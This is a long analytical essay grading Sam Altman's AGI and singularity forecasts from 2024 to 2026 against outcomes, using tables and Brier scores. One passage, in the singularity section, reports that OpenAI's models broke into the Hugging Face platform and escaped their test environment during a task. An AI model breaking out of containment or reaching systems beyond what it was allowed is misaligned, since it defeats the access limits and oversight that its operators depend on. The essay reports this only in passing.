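Investors are still paying high prices for AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, more than any company had before. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offering price and that the company was worth roughly $1.76 trillion by the close. Anthropic is now worth about three and a half times as much as OpenAI was in October 2025, when O'Brien wrote that OpenAI, at $500 billion, could be the world's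 most valuable start-up. Anyone who avoided investing in AI laboratories in August 2025 because of Altman's warning missed one of the largest gains on record.

Anthropic had also just reported a net loss of $104 billion for nine months. If investors eventually pay 25 times its yearly profit, which would be fairly generous for a mature business, Anthropic must earn about $70 billion a year to be worth what they paid on its first day. It may earn that much, but a high share price in November 2026 can't show that there was no bubble in August 2025, because prices keep rising in a bubble until it bursts. Ives's own comparison supports this, since someone who warned about internet shares in 1996 would have been about four years early.

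Global Rift describes the demand for AI as real and questions only whether revenue can grow fast enough to pay for the data centres being built. Four technology giants plan to spend more than $740 billion on data centres this year. If what they buy lasts five years on average, they need almost $150 billion a year in extra income just to recover one year's spending, and they are spending again next year. Much of the money is borrowed, so a shortfall would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

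Many commentators think the AI boom has begun to end. In September, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts expected the long rise in AI shares to stop. On 10 November, as technology shares fell, Labia (2026) wrote in *Economic view* that the boom depended on borrowed money. On 18 November, Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, announced that the AI gold rush "as we knew it" was over. Anthropic's record sale took place the next day. The sale doesn't refute Minevich, who was worried about credit and about companies that finance their own customers, but it shows how hard it is to predict when a boom will end. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, was still arguing the sceptic's case in December. He sells a newsletter about the finances of the AI bubble, so he has an interest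 in the answer too.

*Is AI a bubble?* (Henrikh, 2026), an article posted on X in October, makes the loosest of these arguments. It compares $2.7 trillion of worldwide AI spending with the revenues of a few laboratories, which are still in the tens of billions of dollars. But other companies also earn money from AI. By the article's own account, Nvidia was taking in $96.2 billion a quarter. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending and will shrink if they decide that they have built too much. The article also defines a bubble as a gap between what an industry spends now and what it earns now, which would include any railway still under construction.

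The article gives odds with dates, which Altman never did. In October, bettors put the chance of an AI collapse at 10% by New Year and 21% by the middle of 2027. These figures imply a chance of about 12% in the first half of 2027 if there is no collapse before then. The odds are only as useful as the bettors' definition of a collapse, and a bubble can deflate slowly without meeting that definition.

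## Late 2025 to August 2026: AGI declared past, then dated to the end of 2026

Altman kept making both bold and deflating statements after the summer of 2025, sometimes closer together than before. In January 2025, he claimed to know how to build AGI, then advised cutting expectations fifteen days later. In early 2026, he told Forbes that OpenAI had more or less built AGI, then qualified the statement within days. His bold claims also became harder to reconcile with each other. In December 2025, he suggested that AGI might already have arrived, but eight months later he expected it by the end of 2026.

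### "Whooshed by"

Windows Central reported Altman's remark that AGI might already have "whooshed by", with surprisingly little effect on society. He probably made it in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. The episode notes of Big Technology Podcast list "whether we've hit AGI yet" among the topics, and The AI Corner's newsletter summary, *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, has a section on the idea that AGI might already have happened. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, describes Altman walking into the studio at OpenAI's headquarters on a Tuesday, which was 16 December. OpenAI was then in a "Code Red" over Google's new Gemini 3 model.

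The remark echoes Altman's prediction to Harry Stebbings in November 2024 that AGI would come and go without changing society much. He was now, in effect, saying that the prediction may have been correct. Nobody else could check this, because he didn't name a system or a month.

According to The AI Corner's summary, models are smarter than people in almost every way, with IQs of around 147 to 151, and can handle more than 70% of expert tasks. But they lack continuous learning, which counts against calling them AGI. The IQ figure means little, since psychologists designed those tests to compare people with each other. The 70% figure is a better argument that they have reached AGI, because the definition in OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work.

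In August 2025, Altman's main reason for saying that GPT-5 was not AGI was that it could not learn continuously. Four months later OpenAI's models still could not, so he had to relax his own condition to suggest that AGI had already arrived.

### "A spiritual statement"

Forbes published a profile of Altman in February 2026. Gizmodo quotes him as telling the magazine, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and then saying that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of an item from The Verge, has the same two quotations and places them a few days apart. Altman also said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it needed a big one.

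He didn't say how many. If OpenAI needed ten, and each independently had a 90% chance of arriving by the end of the year, it would have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten by then.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Forbes he didn't think anyone was "anywhere close" to AGI, though he had a commercial interest in its being far off. He added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it." He was right at least about the contract, because the October 2025 agreement was still in force and a literal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to an independent panel of experts. That may be one reason Altman made his statement spiritual, but the quotations don't show it.

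The retreat didn't last long. Later that month, at an event in New Delhi, Altman said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). He found the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing". According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), his main evidence was that AI had gone from high-school mathematics to frontier research in one year. "Pretty close" is consistent with "very close", so by the end of February he had withdrawn only the first half of "have built AGI, or very close to it".

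### The singularity arrives in July

Altman made his next large claim in an interview for founders, the same setting as the "AGI in 2025" exchange. In "How to Start a Startup", a 70-minute episode of Ti Morse's podcast Relentless released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." That week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and reporters linked the disclosure to his remark.

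ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and set off progress that people may struggle to control. Altman's quoted sentences include no definition, so this one seems to be the reporter's, much as Garry Tan had supplied the year 2025. Altman was early by that definition. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that people still chose the research goals and that the industry had not achieved full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly helps build better successors with minimal human guidance.

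Altman uses "singularity" in a milder sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted it with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had argued that the change would come gradually and that people would get used to each new ability. He also wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

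An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and the singularity lies at the centre. Altman had put the world "near the singularity" in January 2025, past the event horizon in June 2025, and inside the singularity in July 2026. These claims are consistent, and they make the July claim a much smaller step than the headlines suggested. They also make it nearly impossible to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, each new AI ability could count as another sign.

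Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not prove the singularity had come. The models had escaped their test environment, but they were working on a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Gary Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the executives making such claims "has actually defined what they mean". He is right about Altman's sentence. Marcus's own prediction, that no single moment of singularity will come this decade, has a deadline, but a judge would have much the same trouble deciding whether it came true.

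On another podcast that summer, *Invest Like the Best*, Altman called AGI very close and put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese account of the episode, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. If so, the threshold had little to do with ARC-AGI, the reasoning test on which he had cited a passing score in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the test's third version, against 66% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard set of tools. Altman also admitted on the podcast that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models, which is more candid than most of what he has said about his own forecasts.

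### The economy's inertia

On 23 August the podcaster David Senra released a conversation with Altman. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, Altman said that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but he had underestimated how slowly the economy and people change. He said companies are slow to change what they buy and how they organise work, and that he is slow to change too. He has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

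TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) quoted Altman's admission in its headline and also reported a survey in which 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. According to *« Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Altman presented the delay as good news because it would make the transition gentler.

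He had already given this explanation at the DealBook Summit in December 2024. The mistake he admitted in August 2026 dated from 2023, and he had publicly corrected it by the end of 2024. But a month after DealBook, he wrote that in 2025 agents might materially change what companies produce, which suggests he didn't always remember the correction.

Altman's admission that disruption had come more slowly than he expected seems at odds with what he said about revenue on *Invest Like the Best*. He recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI had feared its revenue would not keep up with its spending on computing power, and had expanded into consumer apps and media as a hedge. He now thought this sounded absurd, because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected. Both statements can be true, since a company can pay for a great deal of AI long before it reorganises itself, or closes because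 a competitor reorganised first.

The economy may not deserve all the blame. Developpez.com reports that Altman faulted inertia, not the technology. But in Huxiu's summary, he also said that AI products hadn't had their "iPhone moment" and were limited mainly by how little relevant context they had about a user's work. An assistant that doesn't know what is in a company's files is less useful, even if the staff are willing to change. This is close to the weakness he had named in GPT-5.

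### An internal AGI by the end of the year

Three days after the Senra interview, TIME published *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), an article on the company's plans. Heath had interviewed OpenAI's leaders at length. In December 2024, he had written that Altman was lowering the bar for AGI.

Altman now expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. He was enthusiastic about Astra, which OpenAI would release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TIME had watched a demonstration in which 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem. Altman expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

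OpenAI also claimed to be 80% of the way to AGI, according to ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a Russian translation of the TIME article. The number has no unit. If we take it literally, OpenAI needed ten years and eight months for the first 80%, so at a steady pace it would need another two years and eight months for the rest and would reach AGI in the spring of 2029. To finish by December, it would have to go almost eight times as fast. Altman evidently believes progress is speeding up, and it may well be, but in that case the 80% figure is no help in predicting the date.

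The date doesn't conflict with the admission about inertia, because the date is about what a system can do and the admission is about how fast the economy changes. Altman could therefore have been wrong about 2023 and right about 2026. Suppose OpenAI had a system in December 2026 that could do any desk job, and each year a tenth of the companies that hadn't yet reorganised around it did so. Fewer than one company in five would have changed by the end of 2028.

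However, holding both views makes a claim of AGI harder for the listener to test. If OpenAI declares AGI and little happens, Altman can point to inertia, while a sceptic can answer that the system isn't AGI. To tell which explanation is right, we would have to look at the companies that did reorganise. They should pull far ahead of the others if inertia is the problem, but not if the system is too weak.

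### Already past, or still to come

In the TIME interview, Altman treated AGI as something OpenAI had yet to build. MindStudio, a software company, reports on its blog that he said OpenAI wasn't quite there. Eight months earlier, he had said AGI might have "whooshed by". If the definition of AGI stayed the same, it couldn't have been reached already and also be due by December 2026.

The "might" keeps the two claims from flatly contradicting each other. Altman could have thought in December 2025 that there was a 40% chance AGI had arrived and later concluded that it hadn't. But OpenAI's models improved in those eight months, which should have made him more confident that AGI had already arrived, unless the definition changed. To become less confident under the same definition, he would have had to decide that the models of 2025 were weaker than he had thought, and he doesn't seem to have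 said so.

Different definitions remove the conflict more easily. Altman has used or implied at least three.

| What counts as AGI | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Being smarter than people at most questions and short tasks | Arguably already past | Too late to be due |
| Continuing to learn after release | Not reached | Could be due by December |
| Inventing new things that matter | Small discoveries at most | Could be due by December |

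No definition in the table makes both of Altman's statements right. The easiest one makes his December remark that AGI had already passed plausible, but then the date he gave in August makes no sense. On the harder definitions the date makes sense, but AGI had not yet arrived in December. Both statements can be right only if Altman switched to a harder definition between them. People may reasonably change their definitions, but then the AGI due in December 2026 isn't necessarily the one he told Bloomberg would probably arrive during Trump's term, and a success for one forecast wouldn't count as a success for the other.

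The order is stranger still because Altman placed the singularity before AGI. In July he described the world as already in the singularity, with AGI still a few months away, whereas Kurzweil expected human-level AI some sixteen years before the singularity. Altman's claims are consistent only if the singularity is the long, gentle process described in his 2025 essay, with AGI as one event along the way.

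### A forecast that Altman settles himself

The statement to TIME is closer to a proper forecast than anything Altman had said about AGI in the previous two years. It has a deadline of 31 December 2026, and the event is a system existing inside OpenAI by then. It also has a rough probability, because "expects" presumably means more likely than not, though 55% and 95% would both fit.

Altman's forecast is hard to judge because eWeek reported that the company would call the system AGI, while MindStudio reported that Altman himself would. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said that AGI "might be about this model" and, as Fried reported, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." If the president's belief is enough, the forecast arguably came true eight days after TIME published it, but if Altman has to say it, Brockman's remark doesn't count. Days before the release, according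 to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, Altman had described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Together, the three statements don't establish whether OpenAI thinks the question of whether it has reached AGI is worth answering.

The word "internal" further weakens the forecast, because outsiders can't test a system that OpenAI hasn't released, and Altman could say in 2027 that it had existed since December. An independent panel might once have checked such a claim, but the provision for it ended with the Microsoft clause in April. In his January 2025 denial, Altman was also predicting his own company's conduct, but anyone could see whether a product came out.

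Altman's remark about Astra inventing things is the better forecast of the two, even though he gave no deadline or probability. It names a model that other people can use, and mathematicians or biologists can debate whether a particular result matters without relying on OpenAI's judgment.

Altman does not appear to have declared an internal AGI by early December 2026, though he has until the end of the month. If he makes no declaration by then, his forecast should be scored as a miss. If he does declare one, listeners will not know what standard he judged it by.

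## Which of the claims came true

The deadline for Altman's forecast of an internal AGI is a few weeks away, but several of his earlier claims have already passed theirs. The table covers claims from November 2024 to October 2025, both bold ones and ones that lowered expectations. The last column rates confidence in each verdict. This confidence is often lower than the evidence alone would justify because the claims are vaguely worded.

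| Date | Kind | Claim | Hedge | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Bold | AGI, when asked about 2025 | Perhaps only a hope | End of 2025 | No by the charter, arguable by looser definitions | High for the charter, low otherwise |
| Dec 2024 | Deflating | AGI will "matter much less" than people think | "My guess" | None | Open | – |
| Jan 2025 | Bold | AGI during Trump's term | "Probably" | Jan 2029 | Open | – |
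| Jan 2025 | Bold | First agents "join the workforce" | "May" | End of 2025 | Yes, in a weak sense | Medium |
| Jan 2025 | Bold | Agents "materially change the output of companies" | "May" | End of 2025 | No sign of it in most companies | Medium |
| Jan 2025 | Deflating | OpenAI won't deploy AGI "next month" | None | End of Feb 2025 | True | High |
| Feb 2025 | Deflating | People will spend 2025 as they spent 2024 | "Mostly" | End of 2025 | True | High |
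| June 2025 | Bold | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | "Likely" | End of 2026 | True | High |
| June 2025 | Bold | Robots that do tasks in the real world | "May" | End of 2027 | Open | – |
| Aug 2025 | Bold | A shorter wait for GPT-6 than for GPT-5 | No date given | In effect, end of 2027 | True | High |
| Aug 2025 | Bold | A significant discovery outside mathematics | "Would bet" | Late 2027 | Open | – |
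| Aug 2025 | Deflating | Someone will lose "a phenomenal amount of money" | None | None | True, but nearly certain from the start | High |
| Oct 2025 | Bold | An AI research intern | "Plausible" | Sept 2026 | True by OpenAI's own measurements | Medium |
| Oct 2025 | Bold | A "true automated AI researcher" | "Goal" | March 2028 | Open | – |

Altman said in August 2025 that the wait for GPT-6 would be shorter than the almost 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was shorter, at about 13 months. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra by early September 2026.

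In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Thanks For the Memos* that Altman's predictions were bold only if you set aside the word "may" and the question of what counts as a novel insight. AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, and those solutions count as novel insights by any reasonable standard.

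All three deflating claims that can be settled came true, but they were easy to get right. Altman decides whether OpenAI deploys AGI in a given month, somebody loses money in every boom, and most people spend most years much like the year before. Some of the bold claims were also easier to get right than they look, because OpenAI chooses which model to call GPT-6.

### AGI in 2025

Altman's answer to Garry Tan in November 2024 probably wasn't a prediction. If it was, it failed by the charter's definition.

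The best evidence comes from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI, found that the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. These researchers build the models and can use them before anyone else, so if OpenAI had had a system that outperformed people at most work, they would have been among the first to hand their work over to it. Altman usually blames slow change on the economy's inertia, but that is a poor explanation for such modest use by his own researchers.

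OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration*, on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimate that in March 2026, agents finished 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 13%. AI research is harder than most office work, so agents may have done better at other work. But the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and nobody would describe a worker that way if they failed at or needed help with about three-quarters of their two-to-four-hour tasks. These figures also date from almost three months after the deadline.

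The answer is different under the looser definition in "Three Observations", which requires only human-level ability in many fields. Epoch AI reported that by the end of 2025 the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, was 72.6%, slightly above the human score of 72.4%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems scored so that human experts get 1, the best AI scored 1.13 on the five of seven problems it attempted. Someone who accepts such tests as evidence could say that AGI arrived in 2025. Altman came close to saying so that December, when he remarked that it might have "whooshed by".

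We should have low confidence in this second verdict, because a judge would be choosing the standard after seeing the scores. Victor Taelin, a programmer, avoided this problem by defining AGI beforehand. In 2024 he offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Jessica Taylor graded his prediction "False" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of what people had forecast.

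### How a listener's guess becomes Altman's score

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is (p − outcome)², where p is the probability they gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an analyst gives each of three product launches a 70% chance, and two of them happen. She scores 0.09 for each launch that happened and 0.49 for the one that didn't, an average of about 0.22. If she had said 95% each time, she would have scored 0.0025 for each hit and 0.9025 for the miss, an average of about 0.30. That is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% each time, even though she was right about two of the three launches.

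Altman gave no probability for AGI in 2025, so listeners have to supply their own. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year*, about his January 2025 essay, reported that he believed OpenAI would achieve AGI in 2025. In the essay, 2025 appears in the sentence about agents, and the sentence about AGI has no date. A reader of the TechRadar article might reasonably have inferred an 80% chance, while someone who listened to the whole Tan interview and heard Altman express only a hope might have put it at 5%.

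| | Heard as 80% | Heard as 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI did not arrive (the charter) | 0.64 | 0.0025 |
| AGI arrived (a looser definition) | 0.04 | 0.9025 |

Altman's score could therefore be almost perfect or almost the worst possible, and he can't control which once he has spoken. Under the charter's definition of AGI, the listener who took his claim to mean 80% gives him a score 256 times as bad as the listener who took it to mean 5%, but the order reverses under the looser definition. So it makes little sense to publish a Brier score for Altman on this claim without saying who converted his words into a probability.

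Forecasts are easy to score when they include a probability. In 2024 the AI commentator Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, so his Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, is 0.36.

Even a clean score can mislead. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median guess for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which was nine months after McLau's deadline. A researcher who gave 1% for 2025 would still beat McLau on that question, with a score of 0.0001, even if 2054 proves almost three decades too late. Forecasters can fix this by giving a probability for each of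 several deadlines, which Altman has never done for AGI.

### Agents "join the workforce"

Altman wrote in "Reflections" that the first agents "may" start work in 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce. Two days later, NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported in its first line that they "will" join the workforce.

Strictly, a claim that something "may" happen can't turn out false, because even a 10% chance justifies it. A miss scores 0.16 if we read "may" as a 40% chance, and 0.9025 if we follow NDTV and read it as 95%.

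The sentence also makes two claims, one much easier to satisfy than the other. The easier claim is only about the "first" agents joining the workforce, so it would be true if a few companies gave a few agents paid work. Altman declared this part a success in June, when he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that 2025 had seen the arrival of agents that could do "real cognitive work", giving computer code as his example. OpenAI's own researchers were making modest use of coding agents by the end of the year, so the claim is true in this weak sense.

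Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, set a more everyday standard. Newport recounts in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Weil said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year after Altman's essay, Newport concluded that agents had not joined the workforce.

Little evidence from companies in 2025 supports the second claim, about their output. According to Todd, workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of that year, while most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a third, it would have saved less than 2% of working time, and the 5.7% covers any help from AI, not only from agents. The MIT report that unsettled investors in August 2025 also counts against the claim, since it found no return at nearly all organisations.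 Todd adds that AI had no large effect on GDP or employment even by October 2026.

National averages can miss large changes at individual companies, however, and Altman wrote about "companies", not the economy. If agents doubled the output of a thousand small software firms, GDP would hardly move. Businesses and consumers certainly bought more AI. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of the leading laboratories at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. But customers may have paid for agents that changed little.

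Much stronger evidence of agents changing how a company works came from OpenAI in 2026. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

These figures are less dramatic than they sound. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night without producing anything correct still adds to the total. The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to a measure of output, also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably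 won't rise as fast as these numbers. Agents still seem likely to have materially changed the output of at least one company by the summer of 2026, but OpenAI is an unusual company, and that was more than six months too late for the forecast.

Graders disagree about the claim partly because they grade different halves of it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it "Missed" under the label "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", which leaves out the "may" and the part about companies' output. Altman's own verdict in June was about what agents could do in the field where they were strongest. The grade also depends on whether a grader requires change in the typical company or accepts change in a few software teams. Overall, it is fair to say that Altman was right about the direction of change but too early about its effect on companies.

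### Six months that become eighteen

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He writes that a listener would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take between six and eighteen.

Altman's claim about agents covered about twelve months, so we have to decide how the rule applies to a period that short. If delays grow in proportion to the forecast, the claim would take twelve to thirty-six months to come true, and agents should materially change companies' output between January 2026 and January 2028. If leaders are up to a year late whatever the horizon, the deadline is the end of December 2026. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers around June 2026, about 17 months after the essay, which fits both versions, but most other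 companies would need the later deadline.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar claim in March 2025, saying he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim only at Anthropic, where it was most likely to hold, and judged it untrue even there. Taylor also graded it false and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure. Under Todd's rule, Amodei would have had until September 2026. The rule is useful for planning, but a forecast that missed its own deadline should still count as wrong.

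We shouldn't apply the rule to Altman's claim that AGI will probably arrive during Trump's term, which covers 48 months. Scaling the delay in proportion to the forecast's length gives a latest date of January 2037, while a fixed delay of a year gives January 2030, and we can't tell from Todd's evidence which to use. He had only 18 months of results, so no four-year forecast from early 2025 could have come due. Long forecasts are also likely to go wrong differently, because they depend on research that nobody has done yet. In January 2025, Altman could see OpenAI's first agent in testing, less than three weeks before its release. He had no such view of 2029, and AGI may arrive ten years late or even early.

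### An AI research intern by September 2026

During a livestream on 28 October 2025, someone asked Altman when AGI would happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting a number of years. He instead gave a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI also wanted an AI that worked at the level of a research intern by September 2026.

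The intern and the 2028 goal are better to forecast than AGI because each describes a job and has a specific month. But accounts of the livestream differ on how likely OpenAI thought they were. Altman called the 2028 date a goal, and companies often set goals they expect to miss. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, quotes the wording "we think it is plausible". The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said the company "expects" to reach both. If the intern claim came true, its Brier score would be 0.36 for someone who took "plausible" to mean 40%, and 0.04 for someone who took "expects" to mean 80%.

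OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman shortened this to "We now have an AI research intern" at the company's developer conference three weeks later (Constantin, 2026). Cawley's headline called the intern's work "menial tasks", which understates the claim, because a job that takes a skilled researcher several days is not menial.

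Some evidence beyond the company's word supports the announcement. In July, Noam Brown, the researcher who had tried to calm the rumours of January 2025, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Brown works for OpenAI, but he has a record of playing down its progress when he thinks others exaggerate it. By October, agents were also finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

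A researcher who gave the system ten tasks of four to eight hours in October could expect it to complete three or four without human intervention. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had needed at least one intervention. These limits don't disqualify the system as an intern, because human interns need help too and OpenAI's definition allows for direction. The success rates are weaker evidence about tasks that take a few days, which are the hardest part of the definition. OpenAI also set the standard, took the measurements and announced the result, so an outsider can say little more than that the standard was probably met.

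The 2028 goal is much harder. Kahn describes an automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Choosing what to study is the work OpenAI's researchers delegate least, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in August. The agents' abilities also vary by task. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

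Between March and October 2026, the odds that an agent would finish a four-to-eight-hour task unaided rose by a factor of about 3.6. If the odds kept rising at that pace, which is uncertain, agents would finish roughly nine in ten such tasks by March 2028. They would then be very capable assistants, but someone would still have to decide which tasks were worth doing.

### How other forecasters did

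Altman's mixed record looks better or worse depending on whose record we set beside it.

Todd found that most people had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that he had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

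He also checked "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers considered wildly aggressive. Actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. "AI 2027" projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

Taylor reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Of the twelve she graded, one was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth was her own, in which she underestimated how much reasoning models would improve. AI Forecast Ledger's results are similar, with one correct forecast among the five it had settled by September 2026.

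The two sides collected their forecasts differently. Todd relied heavily on panels, where everyone answers the same questions, including people who expect little to happen. Taylor picked specific public predictions, and she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. AI Forecast Ledger is even more selective, because it deliberately records "the loudest" claims. Todd could also count ten more months of fast progress after Taylor's deadlines, which fell at the end of 2025.

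Her warning applies to any list of Altman's claims. If reporters had headlined what he told Harry Stebbings in November 2024 instead of his answer to Tan, he would have a reputation for caution and a better score for 2025.

Epoch AI's review avoids part of this problem because it covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the same set of numbers for the end of 2025. However, the respondents weren't typical. The organisers found them mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

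| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
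| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and badly wrong only on Cybench. Enthusiasts can evidently forecast well if the question is narrow enough. Altman might have done as well forecasting benchmark scores instead of AGI, but we can't tell because he rarely gave a number.

### Capability and economic effect

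So far, Altman's bold claims about what AI can do have proved more accurate than his boldest claim about what it would do to companies. He was right that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 and probably right about an AI research intern. He expected AI to change companies' output sooner than it did, and by August 2026 he admitted making the same sort of mistake in 2023. The main exception is the claim that AGI would arrive in 2025, which he may never have made. That was a claim about capability, and it was wrong by the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

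Six or seven settled claims are too few to establish a pattern, and whether a claim was about AI's effects doesn't quite separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. In February 2025, Altman correctly predicted that people would spend the year mostly as they had spent the last one. He was wrong about AI's effects when he expected them to come quickly.

Other forecasters also made mistakes. Epoch AI's respondents predicted benchmark results well, but they expected more than three times the actual level of public concern and about half the actual revenue. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. People who expected the economy to absorb AI slowly need to explain this rapid growth in sales.

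Revenue of $100 billion is huge for two young companies, but it equals only about 0.3% of annual US GDP, and many of the customers live outside the United States. So revenue can grow fivefold from a small base before it shows up in GDP.

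## Why he alternated: five explanations tested against the dates

We can see from Altman's record how often he was right, but not why he kept raising expectations and then lowering them. The reason affects how a listener should treat his next statement. If he talks up AGI to raise money, the listener should give his bold claims less weight. If reporters exaggerate what he says, the original may be reasonable, and the listener should read it.

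Five explanations are worth testing, because each predicts something about the dates or the wording.

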